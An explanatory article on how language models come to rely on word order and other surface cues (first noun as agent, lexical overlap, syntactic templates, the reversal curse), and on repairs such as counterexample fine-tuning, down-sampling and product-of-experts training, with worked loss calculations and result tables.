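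Even a precise index would consistently retrieve the wrong fact if the model had attached it to the wrong words. Feng and Steinhardt studied how states store the pairs, not how the model forms them. In a templated list, the model could form them by counting, giving the third food to the third person. The list about Alice and Bob rules out simple counting, which would give Carol the plum. But to attach jam to the brother in "Ann, whose brother loves jam, loves pie", the model must first work out the grammar.

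The order of facts also doesn't show who did what within a single fact. Finding the fact "The lawyer saved the author" doesn't settle which of the two did the saving. Using facts such as "Alice loves Bob", Zhou found that the model's state after the question recorded both the number of the fact and whether the question was about the one who loves or the one who is loved. But the steering tests used active sentences, in which the one who loves always comes first. The state could therefore be recording the person's role, as an attention head in BERT seems to do, or just their place in the sentence.

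Order of mention would most directly become a shortcut if a model treated an item's order number as part of the text's meaning. The number is available just before the model answers, so a model asked which of two events happened earlier, or which caused the other, could choose the one mentioned first. Zhou suggests that addressing items by order might help explain why models reason worse when the premises are out of order, but the experiments tested only whether a model retrieves the right item.

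Feng and Steinhardt's method could test whether a model treats order of mention as the order of events. When they swapped the tags on both the people and the countries, the model still matched them correctly, although the swap had reversed its record of which pair came first. Researchers could try the same swap on "The author left after the lawyer called". If the model relies on the word "after", its answer should still be that the call came first, but if it relies on order of mention, its answer should change.

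## Why training favours a cue that is usually right

Zhou's models used order of mention to find a fact without misreading the fact itself. In several earlier experiments, though, a surface cue seemed to decide the answer. This is partly because a cue that is usually right removes most of the error that training is meant to reduce, even if the model has learned no grammar.

### How much loss a cue removes

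Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, measured in nats. A model with no information about which of two answers is right gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 nats.

Suppose that the first noun is the agent in 95% of sentences. A model that knows only this does best by giving the first noun a probability of 0.95 every time. Its average loss is then

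−(0.95 × ln 0.95) − (0.05 × ln 0.05) = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199.

The cue has removed about 71% of the loss. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of sentences that break the rule. The loss is 3.0 nats on each of these sentences and 0.05 nats on each of the others.

The table shows the same formula applied to order cues from earlier sections, assuming in each case that there are two possible answers, which would be equally likely without the cue.

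| Cue | How often it is right | Average loss | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 | 0% |
| First-mentioned event happened first, in annotated articles | 56% | 0.686 | 1% |
| First noun is the agent, in writing | 74% | 0.573 | 17% |
| First noun is the agent, in speech | 93% | 0.254 | 63% |
| Invented example | 95% | 0.199 | 71% |
| Order never varies | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The benefit of using a cue grows steeply as the cue approaches perfect reliability. A cue that is right three times in four still leaves most of the loss.

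The calculation also shows why a model should keep learning after it finds a 95% cue. The exceptions account for most of the remaining loss, so learning the passive could still help a lot. But the model can also reduce that loss without learning grammar, either by memorising the exceptions if there are few of them or by finding a second cue that covers them. MultiNLI made both easy, since very few of its training pairs contradicted the lexical overlap heuristic, and a dropped negation identified about half of those.

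Pre-training gives a model even less reason to learn the passive, because few next-word predictions depend on who the agent is.

### Causes and effects in ordinary text

Joshi and colleagues suggested that their models' position heuristic comes from pre-training, because writers tend to mention causes before effects. To check, they took 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, from two datasets and GPT-4's suggestions. They searched the Pile, a large public collection of text, for documents in which the first mentions of the cause and the effect were within 50 characters of each other, and kept only relations with at least 100 such cases. The cause came first 60.77% of the time.

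A cue that weak reduces the loss in a two-way choice from 0.693 to 0.670, about 3%. The count is also only a rough estimate of what Llama 2 learned from. It comes from the Pile, because Meta hasn't released Llama 2's training data, and it can include sentences where the two words appear close together without any causal claim.

A model can rely almost entirely on order of mention in a multiple-choice test even when order is only a weak cue in its training text, because a weak preference is enough to decide every answer. If the model has no other information and gives the cause-first option a probability of 0.61, that option will be its top choice every time.

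The direction of the fine-tuning results is harder to explain this way. Ordinary text favours naming the cause first, but the models fine-tuned with the later event first preferred sentences that named the effect first. Their behaviour much more likely comes from the fine-tuning data, in which the order never varied (last row of the table), than from the mild imbalance in ordinary text.

### Which cue a model learns

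If every training sentence is active, the first-noun rule and the full grammatical rule both give zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one a model learns. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what does.

| Account | What determines the model's choice | Prediction for order and grammatical role |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Whether the training data distinguish the rules | A model may rely on order wherever patient-first sentences are rare |
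| Simplicity bias | Which rule is simpler | The model learns order first, because finding the role requires the verb form as well |
| Gradient starvation | Which rule lowers the loss first | Learning order leaves little signal for learning roles, unless there are exceptions |
| Extractability | How easily the model can obtain each feature, and how much the data favour one | A model that already represents roles well needs few exceptions |

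Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. Their account explains why a model can learn a shortcut but doesn't predict which one it will learn. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones, predicts that the model will learn simpler shortcuts first.

Once a model has learned to use word order, it learns the verb form more slowly, an effect called gradient starvation. In a two-way choice, an example changes the model roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. At the start of training, 1 − p is 0.5. Once word order has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01, so the signal for learning the verb form is only a fiftieth as strong.

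When a cue is right 95% of the time, a typical sentence has a signal of 0.05 but an exception has one of 0.95, so the model keeps learning about the verb form from passives. Gradient starvation should therefore be severe when there are no exceptions and much milder when there are some. This fits Joshi and colleagues' experiment, in which reversing about one statement in ten narrowed the gap, although the reversed statements also let the model memorise the event numbers in both orders.

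Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why models often don't use grammar after fine-tuning, even though classifiers trained on their internal representations can recover a great deal of it. They proposed that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pre-training and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. Their results supported this, as ease of extraction predicted when models would rely on misleading features.

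To measure extractability, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature, and calculate how much information it needs to get the labels right. This is the feature's minimum description length, which is shorter for features that are easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) follows Lovering and colleagues in using pairs of example types that differ in only one of the two features. Applied to the lawyer and the author, the comparisons would be:

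| Feature to measure | Sentences the probe must tell apart | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer is the agent | "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author" | The lawyer comes first |
| The lawyer comes first | "The lawyer was saved by the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" | The author is the agent |

In the 2023 paper's sentiment tasks, the description length of the misleading feature ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended one. According to the paper's title, training with rewards favoured the features that were easier to extract. *MultiContrievers* (2024) reports that earlier work on grammar found that models rely on a misleading feature when it is very easy to extract.

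Order is probably easier to extract than role in most models. A language model records the position of every word, whereas Denning and colleagues could recover little about roles from most layers of the models they tested. But how easily each can be extracted can vary with the model and the language, which might help explain why Qwen3-VL-8B failed on English passives and was perfect on patient-first Turkish.

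The experiments so far don't settle which account is right. BERT's failures on HANS fit simplicity bias, because checking for shared words is simpler than even the first-noun rule. Its near-perfect score after training on similar pairs fits extractability, because it quickly learned to use roles once the data required them. Lin and colleagues found that shuffling equations stopped a small model from relying on their order, but the model then adopted a different shortcut instead of the intended method. This means that removing one shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the correct rule.

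### Sentence patterns as signs of subject area

A sentence's grammatical pattern can also be an easy cue, even when it has nothing to do with the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this with patterns of word classes, such as adverb, verb, noun. One of their examples is "Where is Paris located?" A model that associates this pattern with geography might answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

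A controlled test used pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of facts based on Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an artistic work's genre, had its own pattern of parts of speech. The words indicated only that the two things were connected. The pattern for countries, for example, could produce "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

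They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples and asked the models to complete the pairs. Some test sentences used the pattern that went with that kind of fact in training, and others used one borrowed from another subject area, such as genres. Each cell gives accuracy with the usual pattern, then with the borrowed one.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
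| Same as in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words of the same classes | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

With training wording, borrowing a pattern lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model's score fell the most. Replacing words with their opposites had little effect as long as the pattern stayed the same. In training, the pattern had always matched the kind of fact, so gradient starvation would be most severe here.

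Two details weaken the conclusion that the models relied on word classes. The models scored at most 24% in the usual subject area on sentences that kept the pattern but used random words, so the pattern alone wasn't enough, and they may also have recognised particular words or phrases. The neutral wording also gave few clues besides the pattern to the kind of fact wanted, since Paris has an "established relationship" with many things besides France, so using the pattern to guess the kind of answer was partly a sensible response to an unclear question.

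Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in released models, using standard instructions for judging whether a message is positive or negative. With synonyms substituted into the instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on patterns that counted as familiar and 48% on other patterns. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

These gaps are less convincing than those from the controlled test. The researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model would probably do better on the first group after words were swapped for synonyms, even if sentence patterns had no influence. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that these models trained on the dataset. They didn't test reasoning models.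 They also report that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### The reversal curse

Training on facts in one order can also leave a model unable to recall them in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always put the name first, and another 30 always put the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set stated other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

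| Training order | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the last column, the model failed almost every time. For facts trained with the name first, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same dataset. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference.

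When the statement was in the prompt, however, GPT-3 reversed it correctly in 100% of cases, and even a version with 350 million parameters scored at least 96.67%. The models could infer the reversed fact from a sentence in the prompt but couldn't retrieve it from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This comparison is less controlled, because the second set of questions covered only parents GPT-4 had already named, and the model might have avoided some questions for privacy reasons. However, base versions of Llama, which had no later training that might discourage such answers, showed the same imbalance.

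### Learning from left to right

A model that predicts the next word sees "Daphne Barrington" before it predicts the description, so training raises p(description | name). Answering the reversed question requires p(name | description). The two are mathematically related:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description).

If the network applied this formula, learning the first probability would also raise the second. But it predicts each word from the words before it, and the training sentence did not require it to predict this name from this description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may store information about the description with the name, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes part of the problem to the training objective.

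*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. After learning who each wife's husband is, the model gives the correct wife the same score as every other wife when the question starts with the husband. This matches the finding that GPT-3 favoured the correct name no more than a random one.

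Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare. A rare fact is more likely to appear in only one order. They trained on every text twice, once normally and once backwards, keeping chosen units such as names intact in the backwards version. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

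Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of such training matters. They showed models most facts in both orders but held back the reversed version of some. Models given ordinary next-word training still scored near zero on the held-back versions. The researchers compared this training with two methods that hide words. One trained a model to fill gaps using the words on both sides, as BERT does. The other showed a next-word model a sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence.

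| Test | Filling gaps | Next-word training with gapped copies | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Reading in both directions wasn't enough by itself. Accuracy fell to zero when the first item of the fact was never hidden, because the models then never had to infer it from the second. The two methods used different models for the nonsense words and celebrities, so the gap between the first two columns doesn't show which method is better.

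Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored a fact and its reverse as two entries, rather than one they could read either way. The models' internal representations of the two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. The researchers tested only for linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible.

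Ma and colleagues tried to avoid training on reversed facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented married couples. The training data stated that Alice's husband was Bob, and also included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information. The model then answered nearly 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with about zero without the added sentences. The added sentences still trained the model to predict Alice after a description of Bob, so the result is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding. Adding the simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work.

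The added statements also created a shortcut. A model can complete "The wife of Alice's husband is" by copying the name after "wife of", without knowing anything about the marriage. A model that does this would answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, much sooner than it learned to reverse the facts. It then partly unlearned the shortcut, but later began to use it again. This is unusually direct evidence that a model learns an easy cue first, and that the cue can keep interfering with the intended rule.

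### Why the reversal curse is not a shortcut

A word-order shortcut gives a model an answer, though it may be wrong. With the reversal curse, the model can't access a fact, so it gives the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Putting the fact in the prompt fixes this, but a model that relies on word order can still misread a passive sentence in its prompt.

People also find it harder to recall a sequence such as the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one in their models.

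Reversing a fact correctly also requires more than swapping its names. "Alice is Bob's wife" becomes "Bob is Alice's husband", and "The lawyer saved the author" becomes "The author was saved by the lawyer". A model that learned to swap the names in every sentence would turn the second example into "The author saved the lawyer", which describes a different event. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only a valid inverse as a reversal and warns that just swapping the names may test "inappropriate over-reversal".

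## Testing for the shortcut and removing it

Suppose a model picks the right agent in every active sentence about the lawyer and the author, and the wrong one in every passive. It seems to be taking the first noun for the agent, but that conclusion holds only if four things are true:

1. The model answers correctly where the cue and the meaning agree.
2. It answers wrongly where they come apart.
3. Its wrong answers are the ones the cue predicts, rather than random ones.
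4. Nothing else that differs between the two sets of sentences would produce the same wrong answers.

A decoupled test can establish the first three. The fourth is harder to establish, because passive and active sentences differ in more than the order of their nouns.

### Other reasons for the same wrong answers

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers one answer | The same answer on items without the cue | Include such items, and reverse the answer labels |
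| The model misinterpreted the task | Errors on agent-first sentences too | Test those sentences, and add worked examples to the prompt |
| The test sentences are unusual | Errors on other unusual sentences, even where the cue is right | Include unusual sentences in which the cue is right |
| The training data never ruled the cue out | The errors of a shortcut, which a few counterexamples cure | Fine-tune the model on a few counterexamples |

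HANS alone can't rule out a preference for one answer, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets the same scores as one that relies on lexical overlap. BERT's 84% accuracy on MultiNLI is evidence against a fixed answer, because giving the same answer every time would get about a third right.

Misinterpreting the task is mainly a risk with prompted models. The base versions of Llama 3.1 did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with one. The example probably clarified the task, since a single example can hardly teach a model English grammar. ROLECUE's separate questions about the image and the sentence also help identify this problem.

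Errors on unusual sentences are the hardest to interpret. A model that can't parse a passive may fall back on treating the first noun as the agent. It is then relying on word order, but its errors are weak evidence of how it handles sentences it can parse. This explanation is easier to test in languages that put the patient first without a passive.

Under the last explanation, the model does use the cue but may still be capable of something better. The fault may lie with the training data if they fit both the cue and the grammar.

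### Fine-tuning on a few counterexamples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned the last check into a method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took a model that failed a challenge set, fine-tuned it on a small number of examples from that set, and tested it again on both the challenge data and the original data.

| Original test | Challenge test | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked such examples |
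| Accuracy holds | Stays low | The model can't handle the phenomenon |
| Accuracy falls | May rise | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artefacts that the other lacks |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applied this method to ESIM and DA, two of the models that later failed HANS. One challenge set added "and true is true" to each MultiNLI hypothesis, so that it contained words the premise lacked. Another added "and false is not true", which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. After fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on ordinary pairs and on each of these sets, and it stayed as accurate on ordinary pairs. Neither model improved much on a set with misspelt words.

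On a numerical reasoning set, ESIM closed the whole gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell substantially. It probably hadn't learned arithmetic, because three simple rules are enough to score over 80% on that set. For example, 35% of the items have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral. Fine-tuning may have just replaced one shortcut with another.

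The two successes are open to a similar doubt, because both sets attach the same phrase to every hypothesis. A model can learn to skip a fixed phrase without learning anything about negation or shared words. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in question answering, using a challenge set that put a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. Fine-tuning one model on 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 7%. The model could have learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the possibility that such fine-tuning overfits a model to artefacts in the challenge set.

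Ordinary accuracy also fell in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which describes a version of RoBERTa that judged statements against tables of facts. Fine-tuning the model on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples raised its accuracy on counterfactual tests but lowered it on the original ones.

BERT's near-perfect score on HANS after extra training is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the extra pairs came from the same templates as the test. BERT may have learned to use grammar, or only to recognise the templates. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) examines whether BERT lacks the necessary syntax or has it but doesn't use it. If BERT lacks it, training on pairs with the nouns swapped should help with swaps and little else. If BERT has it, the same training should also help with constructions that don't appear in those pairs.

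### One hundred copies of BERT

An experiment without any extra training data provides evidence that BERT has some of the syntax it needs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same training pairs. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs.

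On ordinary data from MultiNLI's development set, any two copies gave the same answer for 93.1% of the pairs on average, but their answers on HANS were very different.

| Test pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
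| – relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| – conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, passive, entailed | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Each HANS template has 1,000 pairs, so chance in the choice of test items can't explain why accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. The 0% on swapped pairs in the original HANS study came from one run, and other runs of the same model did much better. All the runs started from the same BERT and none saw extra examples, so BERT must already have contained information that distinguishes at least some swapped sentences.

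As in the original study, nearly every run accepted the hypothesis after a passive premise, no matter who the premise named as the agent. So even the runs that used word order in active sentences did not use it in passives.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these runs, one that made some use of syntax and one that treated sentences more or less as bags of words. It cites a finding that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss, meaning that the weight settings between them have higher loss.

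McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on MultiNLI can reach many solutions about equally easily, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. This supports the view that the training data didn't rule out the shortcut. It also means a single run can't show whether a repair worked, because rerunning the training without the repair could have raised the score as much.

### Adding and removing examples

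The simplest repair makes the cue uninformative by adding data. For the first-noun rule, it would work like this:

1. Take a sentence that fits the rule, such as "The lawyer saved the author".
2. Add a partner in which the same person comes first but the other one acts: "The lawyer was saved by the author".
3. Train the model on both, with the correct agent for each.

The first noun is now the agent in exactly half of the sentences, so relying on word order alone no longer lowers the loss. Researchers call the partner sentence a counterfactual example because it changes the answer while changing as little else as possible. Partial balancing can also help. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment on causes, one reversed statement in ten narrowed the gap.

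Down-sampling gets the same balance by deleting examples that fit the rule, which can discard much of the data. Cutting the actives in Stoops and Montag's counts to match the number of passives would keep about 51% of the sentences in writing and 15% of those in speech.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how much performance models lose when word cues are removed from the SNLI training data. They collected patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps, such as "dog" and "sleeping" with any one word between them. They deleted every training example containing a pattern that appeared with one label more often than a chosen threshold. To separate the effect of removing the patterns from that of having less data, they also trained models on random samples of the same size. The table gives the results for ESIM. In the hard items, every pattern suggests a wrong label.

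| Threshold | Training data kept | All test items: filtered / random sample | Hard items: filtered / random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 86.2% / 86.9% | 70.9% / 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 83.8% / 85.9% | 68.8% / 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 19.8% | 78.6% / 83.6% | 63.6% / 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 65.3% / 76.8% | 53.8% / 48.9% |

Models trained on filtered data always did better on the hard items than models trained on a random sample of the same size. But only the mildest filter clearly improved on the first row, which is the useful comparison for someone with the full dataset. It gained 2.7 points on hard items and lost 1.4 points overall. The two strictest filters deleted so much data that the model did worse on the hard items as well.

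Balancing can fail for other reasons too. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of hospital data rather than language, found that balancing disease rates between hospitals often, but not always, improved a model trained on data from both.

### Letting a second model absorb the cue

Product-of-experts training keeps all the data and changes what the model learns from each example. It uses two models during training. A deliberately biased model sees only the cue, and the main model sees the whole text. For each possible answer y, their probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to sum to 1:

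p(y) = b(y) × m(y) / Σ b(y′) × m(y′),

where b is the biased model's probability, m is the main model's, and the sum runs over all the answers. Training adjusts the main model to reduce the loss of the combined prediction. Afterwards, the developers discard the biased model and use the main one alone.

Suppose 95 of 100 sentences are active and the biased model always gives the first noun a probability of 0.95. The main model starts at 0.5 for each noun, so the combined prediction initially equals the biased model's. As with gradient starvation, the size of each example's gradient is roughly 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer.

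| Sentences | Ordinary training: pull per sentence / total | With the biased model: pull per sentence / total |
|---|---|---|
| 95 actives, pulling towards the first noun | 0.5 / 47.5 | 0.05 / 4.75 |
| 5 passives, pulling towards the second noun | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.95 / 4.75 |

In ordinary training, active sentences have a much larger total effect than passive ones, so the main model learns to choose the first noun. With the biased model, the two effects cancel out, so choosing the first noun doesn't lower the main model's loss. The main model can still lower its loss by learning to use the verb form, which distinguishes actives from passives.

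The pressure to learn also lasts longer. If the main model gives the right noun in a passive a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is only

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32,

so passives continue to change the model.

The cancellation depends on how confident the biased model is. If it gave the first noun a probability of 0.99 while actives remained at 95%, the totals would be 0.95 for the actives and 4.95 for the passives, and the main model would start to learn the opposite rule, that the second noun is the agent. Someone also has to choose the cue for the biased model to learn.

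### Finding cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the choice of cue. Their system, published in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep only patterns that accompany a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back.
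3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier now gives the associated label a lower probability, it was using the pattern.
4. The researchers use the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifier, with product-of-experts training or another method.

The third step changes the cue but keeps the meaning, so it tests reliance on the cue more directly than a low score does. For word order, this would mean rewriting "The lawyer saved the author" as "The author was saved by the lawyer" and checking whether the model still identifies the lawyer as the rescuer.

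On MultiNLI, the first two steps reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. Three measured shared words, six looked for words such as "never" and "no", and one compared the sentences' lengths. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model was found to use the pattern with the strongest link to a label, which was "always" or a similar word in the premise and "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. This pattern raised the odds of contradiction tenfold in the data, but removing it had no significant effect on either model. That test had only 27 usable pairs, so it could have missed a real effect.

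A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs kept their original label. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

The next table shows accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
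| BERT-base, ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |

BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs rose by about 45 percentage points, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. That is a good trade-off if the gain is reliable. The three repaired runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. The spread the researchers report for ordinary training implies that none of the three ordinary runs scored above about 21%, so the repair almost certainly helped.

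The size of the improvement is less clear. The 100 ordinary copies of BERT averaged 28% on these pairs, and the best reached 55%. Measured against that average, the gain would be about 26 points instead of 45, though the two studies used different training settings.

The gain also doesn't seem to depend entirely on finding the right cue. When Ravuru and Srivastava gave the biased model only single words that correlate with a label, with no measure of shared words, BERT still reached about 40% on the lexical overlap pairs. They ran this test with only one random seed, and one of the three runs with UNMASK's patterns did slightly worse. Product-of-experts training may therefore help partly by giving more weight to difficult examples in general.

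The repaired models also still used the cues. On edited pairs held out of training, product-of-experts training reduced the effect of removing a pattern by 52% on average, again with wide variation between runs. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, with ordinary training, improved HANS scores more than any repair of BERT did. Better pre-training may be the more effective remedy where a developer has the choice.

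### Training on a model's own output

Later training could also undo a repair by reintroducing the cue. Developers often train models on text from similar models, and a generator that has learned a shortcut might pass it on. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MultiNLI as a classifier and another to write new MultiNLI-style pairs, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of those pairs.

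The researchers expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. They repeated the experiment with six classifiers, which had already been trained on anywhere from no MultiNLI examples to nearly the full training set. Only the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples clearly showed the expected pattern. Further training on real MultiNLI pairs usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than training on synthetic pairs, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected.

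The synthetic data itself helps to explain this. The table counts pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

| | MultiNLI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entailed pairs with full overlap | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Share of neutral pairs with full overlap | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Share of contradictions with full overlap | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Overlapping pairs that are entailments | 90% | 92% |

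Overlapping pairs were about twice as common in the synthetic data, but overlap predicted entailment only slightly better than before, so a classifier that already relied on overlap had little more to gain from it.

Zhang and Pavlick then built a synthetic set in which all the entailed pairs had full overlap and no other pairs did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell towards zero. So synthetic data can strengthen a shortcut if it is biased enough, but this generator's ordinary output was not that biased. Both copies were small and from the same model family, and the experiment covered only one heuristic in detail.

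### Can developers balance every cue?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing is bound to fail because too little leaves misleading correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI for links to a label. Those words form some 390 million pairs, far more than the dataset's 570,000 items, so nobody could balance every combination a model might use.

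Balancing the data so that the first noun no longer predicts the agent is harmless, because passives such as "The lawyer was saved by the author" provide real counterexamples. But noun order and verb form together predict the agent perfectly. Making that combination uninformative would require labelling the author as the agent in half of the sentences that read "The lawyer saved the author", which would teach the model that English grammar doesn't matter.

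Removing too much can make a model much less accurate. UNMASK found ten words or phrases that predict the verdict of a film review, such as "stupid" and "superb". The researchers could test eight of them, and removing any of these from a review without changing its verdict barely affected BERT's answer. When they retrained BERT to remove its reliance on the eight anyway, most methods changed its accuracy by half a point or less. But LEACE, which instead deletes information about chosen features from the model's internal representations, lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, presumably because words like "stupid" are part of what makes a review negative.

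The objection is strongest against a plan to balance everything, but few repairs need to go that far. Eisenstein's causal definition would limit balancing to features that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a director's name. UNMASK's editing step narrows it further, to patterns that the model demonstrably uses. Neither criterion settles what to do about word order, because order should affect the answer and models do use it. The repair has to weaken the rule that uses order alone while preserving the one that combines order with verb form. Adding passives does this, but deleting information about order from the model would not, because both rules depend on it.

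### Which repairs apply to order

Most of this work concerns words rather than order.

| Repair | Tested on word cues | Tested on order or position |
|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples | Negation, shared words | HANS and PAWS pairs; reversed statements about timing |
| Down-sampling | Word patterns in *HypoNLI* | No published test found |
| Product of experts | Words, overlap and length in UNMASK | No published test found |
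| Stating the rule during training | Identity terms in online comments | Choosing between two numbers |

The HANS and PAWS pairs address the opposite problem, too little attention to word order. The first-noun rule gets the swapped pairs right, so a higher score on them could mean that a repair has replaced one shortcut with the other. Including entailed passives in the test guards against this, because the first-noun rule gets them wrong.

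Joshi and colleagues' reversed statements do address overuse of order, although mixing the two orders left the *post hoc* fallacy in place.

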